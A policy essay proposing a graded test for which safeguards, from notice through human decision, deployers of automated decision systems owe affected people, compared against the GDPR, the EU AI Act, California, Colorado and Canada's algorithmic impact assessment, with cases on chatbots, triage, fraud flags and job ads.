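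Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the user's freedom to decline doesn't protect somebody else who bears the outcome. The question about ends comes last because it is the hardest for an outsider to answer. A shop's recommendations usually serve the shop as well as the customer, so one workable standard is whether the shop would recommend the same thing if it made the same profit on every item.

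### What a decision calls for

A no to one of these questions doesn't prove that anyone needs an appeal. A cinema app that promotes whichever film has the most empty seats serves the cinema's ends, but its customers lose very little. Five more questions help to settle what the deployer owes:

- How much could a wrong result cost her?
- Can the deployer undo the harm, and how quickly?
- Might she know something relevant that is missing from her file?
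- Do reasonable people disagree about what the system should aim for?
- How much power does the deployer have over her alternatives?

The harm from a wrong decision depends partly on how quickly it is corrected. A wrongly blocked bank card is a nuisance if the bank unblocks it in an hour, but after a month its owner may have missed her rent. If people disagree about a system's aim, making it more accurate won't resolve the disagreement, because someone first has to choose what it should be accurate about. The decision-maker's control over a person's alternatives also matters. An applicant refused by one of thirty landlords can try the other twenty-nine, but a benefits agency has no competitors. If all thirty landlords buy the same screening report, an applicant refused by one may also have few real alternatives.

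| Safeguard | What the deployer does | When to require it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells her that software is steering her or deciding about her | Always |
| Reasons | Gives the main reasons for the result in her case | She can't decline cheaply, and the result matters to her |
| Data correction | Shows her the facts it used, corrects errors and runs the system again | The result matters and depends on facts about her |
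| Review | Has someone who can change the result consider what she sends | The stakes are substantial, especially if she may hold facts that her file lacks |
| Human decision | Has a person decide before the result takes effect | The harm would be serious and hard to undo, and a person can add missing facts or a judgement about values |
| No automation | Doesn't use the system for that decision | The harm would be serious and hard to undo, and the deployer can't show that the system works or that anyone would catch its errors in time |

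A heavier safeguard normally includes the lighter ones above it in the table. When the person has no alternative, the deployer should move to heavier safeguards sooner. The table omits accountability because the deployer is accountable for the whole system, regardless of what it owes each person.

The bank acts on the loan applicant's score of 0.65, she can't decline the result, and the threshold serves the bank's profit. A wrong refusal might cost her \$1,000, and the bank could reverse it within days. She may have a payslip or a hospital letter that the bank hasn't seen. Few people object to a bank caring about repayment. So the bank owes her notice, reasons, a way to correct her data, and a review, but software may make the first decision. If the bank used the same score to decide whether to repossess her home, a person should make the first decision.

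The test doesn't produce a number, and two people could honestly disagree about whether \$1,000 is substantial. Legislators have to be more definite.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR sets an open standard, covering decisions with "legal" or "similarly significant" effects. Stopping someone's benefit has a legal effect. Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, whether an effect is similarly significant depends on whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Even when Article 22 doesn't apply, other laws often require review and transparency, according to LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide to human review in Britain.

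The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by using lists of products and purposes. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts or toys, or if its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence a decision.

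Most duties attached to the list have not started. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records a delay of 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national arrangements. Neither reason has much to do with how badly a wrong decision hurts someone, so the delay shouldn't count as evidence that these uses need fewer safeguards.

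California and Colorado also list fields. California's "significant" decisions concern loans, housing, education, work and health care. Colorado's "consequential" decisions cover the same fields plus insurance and essential public services. They include offering someone terms so much worse that the person is effectively shut out.

| Rule | What brings a decision within it | Does it cover a score that an employee weighs? |
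|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant effects | Only if the decision, or the score itself, still counts as solely automated |
| AI Act | A use on the high-risk list | Usually, if the score materially influences the outcome |
| California | Providing or denying something in a listed field | Not if the employee's involvement meets the state's conditions |
| Colorado | Access, pay or seriously worse terms in a listed field | Yes, if the score materially influences the outcome |
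| Canada | A federal decision affecting legal rights, privileges or interests | Yes |

Colorado's law provides several of the graded safeguards. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review and correct her data, such as an income recorded as 24,000 instead of 42,000. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

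An open standard can cover harms that nobody foresaw, though people may not learn whether it covers theirs until they reach court. With a list, deployers know in advance what the law requires, but the law doesn't cover harms outside the listed fields, however serious.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada's federal departments score their own systems with a questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about measures to reduce the risks, worth up to 77. The share of the 169 points determines the level:

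- Level I, little or no impact, up to 25%;
- Level II, moderate impact, 26–50%;
- Level III, high impact, 51–75%;
- Level IV, very high impact, above 75%.

It also matters how long the effects last and whether officials can reverse them. The 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets safeguards for each level of decision, from Level I, where effects are often brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are often irreversible and perpetual.

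Under that text, a department must publish a general explanation of how the system works even at Level I. From Level II, it must explain each refusal to the person concerned, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 were intended to increase transparency, improve testing and make senior officials more accountable. Under the May 2026 guidance for the questionnaire, human involvement still increases with the level, and departments must offer any applicable recourse options at every level.

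Of the five legal rules, this one is closest to the proposed test, because it grades safeguards and counts reversibility. But its points system can remove a safeguard even when a wrong decision would do just as much harm. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, which is 53%, or Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 of the 77 points for reducing risks, it may deduct 15% from the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II, where the 2023 text doesn't require a human to decide.

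The weights are also debatable. Questions about the impact on people and the environment supply at most 52 points, compared with 55 for questions about data. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision, but no other points, would have 60 points, or 36%, and reach only Level II. In practice it would probably score more, for example for using personal data. Officials who don't know an answer are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option, so not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer.

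The proposed test avoids this averaging because reassuring answers about data cannot offset a serious, irreversible harm. But outsiders can check a questionnaire more easily than a judgement, and Canadian departments must publish their results.

### Traffic on a residential street

For the driver, the navigation app is guidance. The residents of the street never see the recommendation and can't turn the cars away, so the five further questions apply to them. Each car does a resident almost no harm, and the app's operator can reverse the effect by changing the route. The residents may know about a school gate that isn't on the map.

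Residents may also disagree with the operator about what the street is for. If 600 drivers save three minutes each, the total is 30 hours, but that doesn't settle whether 40 households should lose a quiet road.

The safeguards should fit the group, since it would be silly to give every household an appeal against every car. The operator should publish how it treats local roads and let residents report hazards, and someone with the authority to change the routing should answer the city's complaints. The city can also settle the disagreement about values itself by closing the street to through traffic.

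### A chatbot's wrong answer about a benefit

A woman asks an agency's chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit, and it wrongly tells her that she doesn't. This looks like guidance because she could still apply, but she takes the answer as the agency's own and so doesn't know that applying would be worthwhile.

If a chatbot wrongly tells someone she doesn't qualify for a benefit and she never applies, the agency hasn't refused her, so she has nothing to appeal. Suppose 10,000 eligible people use the chatbot, 3% are wrongly told they don't qualify, and half of those don't apply. Then 150 people miss out on the benefit, and none of them appears in the agency's figures on refusals or appeals.

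New Zealand's injury scheme uses software that can accept claims but not decline them. The chatbot could work similarly, telling people when they seem to qualify and helping them apply, but referring anyone who seems not to qualify to a caseworker. The agency should also keep a record of each conversation, so that someone who applies late because of a wrong answer can claim from the day they asked.

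There is a precedent for holding deployers to what their chatbots tell people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Colorado's law excludes conversational tools if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids such use. The exclusion makes sense for a general chatbot that somebody misuses to screen tenants. It would be a poor excuse for a company whose own chatbot answers questions about eligibility, because a usage policy doesn't help someone who decided not to apply after reading the chatbot's answer.

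### Job advertisements that some people never see

People who see a targeted job advertisement can ignore it, but the targeting also affects people who don't see it, and they have nothing to decline.

In a field test published in 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology that they had designed to be gender-neutral, but it reached over 20% more men than women. This was probably because other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that kept costs down showed the advertisement to more men.

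Missing one job advertisement does little harm, but someone may miss most of the openings in her field if every employer advertises through the same system. Reasons and appeals won't help her, because she doesn't know what she missed. Instead, the platform should measure who sees job advertisements, an outside auditor should check the results, and employers should also post vacancies where anyone can search for them.

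Lawmakers disagree about this case. The AI Act's high-risk list, as passed in 2024, includes targeted job advertisements, while California and Colorado exclude advertising. The European choice seems better, since a person can lose a chance at a job before she applies.

### A removed post

A user whose post is removed can't decline the removal. The loss may be as minor as a joke or as serious as a small shop's only way of reaching customers. The platform can restore the post, but if most readers would have seen it in the first two days, restoring it a week later does little good. The user may also know the context, for example that she quoted a threat to report it. People disagree about what speech to allow, and a large platform limits her alternatives because her readers are there.

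These answers support giving reasons and a quick review for every removal, but not requiring a human decision beforehand, because some posts threaten people who also need protection, and a large platform's staff could not read everything in time. The platform could reserve prior human decisions for closing accounts, where a mistake does more harm. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms can't decide users' complaints solely by automated means, so a person must be involved in the appeal. Colorado's law excludes content moderation entirely.

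### A fraud flag with secret reasons

Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 accounts are fraudulent. Its software flags 90 of them, but also 1% of the honest accounts. Of the 1,089 flagged accounts, 999 (about 92%) are honest. A flag therefore justifies looking more closely at an account, but not closing it.

The bank is justified in keeping the software's rules and thresholds secret because fraudsters might otherwise learn to avoid detection. As long as it only examines its own records, it can keep the flag secret too. Once it freezes an account, it should tell the holder which transactions it questions. If that would reveal too much, an independent reviewer should see the reasons in confidence, hear from the holder and have the power to release the money. The freeze should end after a fixed time unless the reviewer renews it.

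Colorado's law does not count fraud prevention among consequential decisions, and the AI Act's entry on credit scoring, as passed in 2024, excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Such exceptions go further than secrecy requires, because they also remove protections from the 999 honest customers. Article 22 of the GDPR has no general exception for fraud, and part of the case against Uber concerned drivers it had suspended on suspicion of fraud.

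### Emergency triage with no time for an appeal

For software that ranks patients in an emergency department, nearly every question in the test has the most worrying answer. The patient may be unconscious, a mistake may kill her, and people disagree about who should come first when there are too few beds. A nurse can usually examine her and decide, but after a train crash there may not be enough nurses, and an appeal would come too late.

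The safeguards then have to come earlier. The hospital should settle its priorities in public and test the software on past patients, including groups whose symptoms it might misread. Staff should keep checking people who are waiting, and an auditor should study what happened to them.

It would also help if the software could raise a patient's priority but not lower it. If nurses miss 8 of every 100 urgent patients and the software catches 5 of them, only 3 go unnoticed. But the software will also move some people forward who could have waited, which makes the urgent queue longer. The hospital therefore has to measure whether patients do better overall.

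The AI Act's original list includes emergency triage. If a hospital has good evidence that triage software alone ranks patients better than exhausted staff can after a disaster, it should probably use the software, even though the patients can't contest the result.

### Systems that outperform people

Triage suggests a broader objection, that the test may burden systems that make fewer mistakes than people. Requiring staff to decide instead would then add mistakes.

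This is a good argument against requiring a human decision everywhere. It is weaker against requiring notice, reasons, data correction and review, because they leave the software's first decision in place. The test requires a human decision only when a person can add something, and the bail studies show why the deployer should have to check whether that person does. If the people making these decisions worsen the results and nobody disputes the aim, the deployer should drop the human decision and keep the review.

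Accuracy is also only part of fairness. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* separates substantive fairness, which includes accuracy and non-discrimination, from procedural fairness, which includes transparency, due process and a right to explanation. A system can do well on substantive fairness but badly on procedural fairness.

The objection is partly right, because safeguards take time and money, and a small lender might give up good software and return to worse loan officers. But the five questions apply equally well to human decisions. If the lender must offer similar explanations and reviews whether a person or software decides, it gains little by avoiding software. Regulators can also ask for less when less is at stake. *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends this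 for human oversight.

### Small harms that add up

Suppose an app wastes 30 seconds a day for each of its two million users because longer visits bring in more advertising revenue. Together, the users lose nearly 17,000 hours a day. The app fails the question about ends, but the stakes for any one user are so low that the test requires little more than notice.

The objection is right. Asking about one person and one result can't reveal a harm that is spread across millions of people, or one that builds up slowly for the same person. The residential street and the job advertisements have the same problem. Someone has to add up the effects, and the people affected usually can't, because each sees only her own.

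That work belongs to deployers, auditors and regulators. Canada's guidance suggests reviewing a system's assessment more often when it affects many people. Colorado's 2026 law moved in the other direction by dropping mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado governor signs SB 189 significantly amending the state's AI law* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law also removed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law mostly gives rights to people who have already had an adverse outcome, so it offers little to someone who never saw a vacancy. Passing the proposed test shows only that nobody needs an individual appeal, so widely used systems need a separate check of their total effects.

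### Calling a decision advice

A deployer could also try to escape the test by describing its decisions as recommendations. *When is a decision automated* discusses a tool that the British Home Office used from 2015 to 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officers looked more closely at applicants rated as higher risk. The Home Office maintained that the tool only allocated applications and didn't decide them.

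But allocation can change results. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 equally sound applications, and 50 in each group have a small irregularity. Officers find 10 of these in the group they examine briefly and 40 in the group they examine closely. If they refuse every application in which they find an irregularity, the closely examined group gets four times as many refusals, although nobody recommended refusing any particular applicant.

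Under the proposed test, the label makes no difference. The applicants bore the outcome and could not decline the sorting, so the Home Office would have owed them more than disclosure. Some existing rules are similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support a decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the guidelines also treat connected systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless.

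The rules leave other gaps. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but even those would not be binding. Classification under the AI Act also depends on a system's intended use, which the provider describes. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that, in Colorado, a company might argue that a system didn't materially influence decisions if a person independently reviewed every output along with the underlying information. That argument is fair if the review is real, but *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

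The test isn't enough by itself, because the deployer usually holds the records that would show how its staff use the output. The deployer should therefore have to prove that staff treat the output as a recommendation, by comparing what they decide with and without the score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments document complaints and human overrides and use them to find problems. If a deployer has kept no such records, a regulator should treat its recommendations as decisions.
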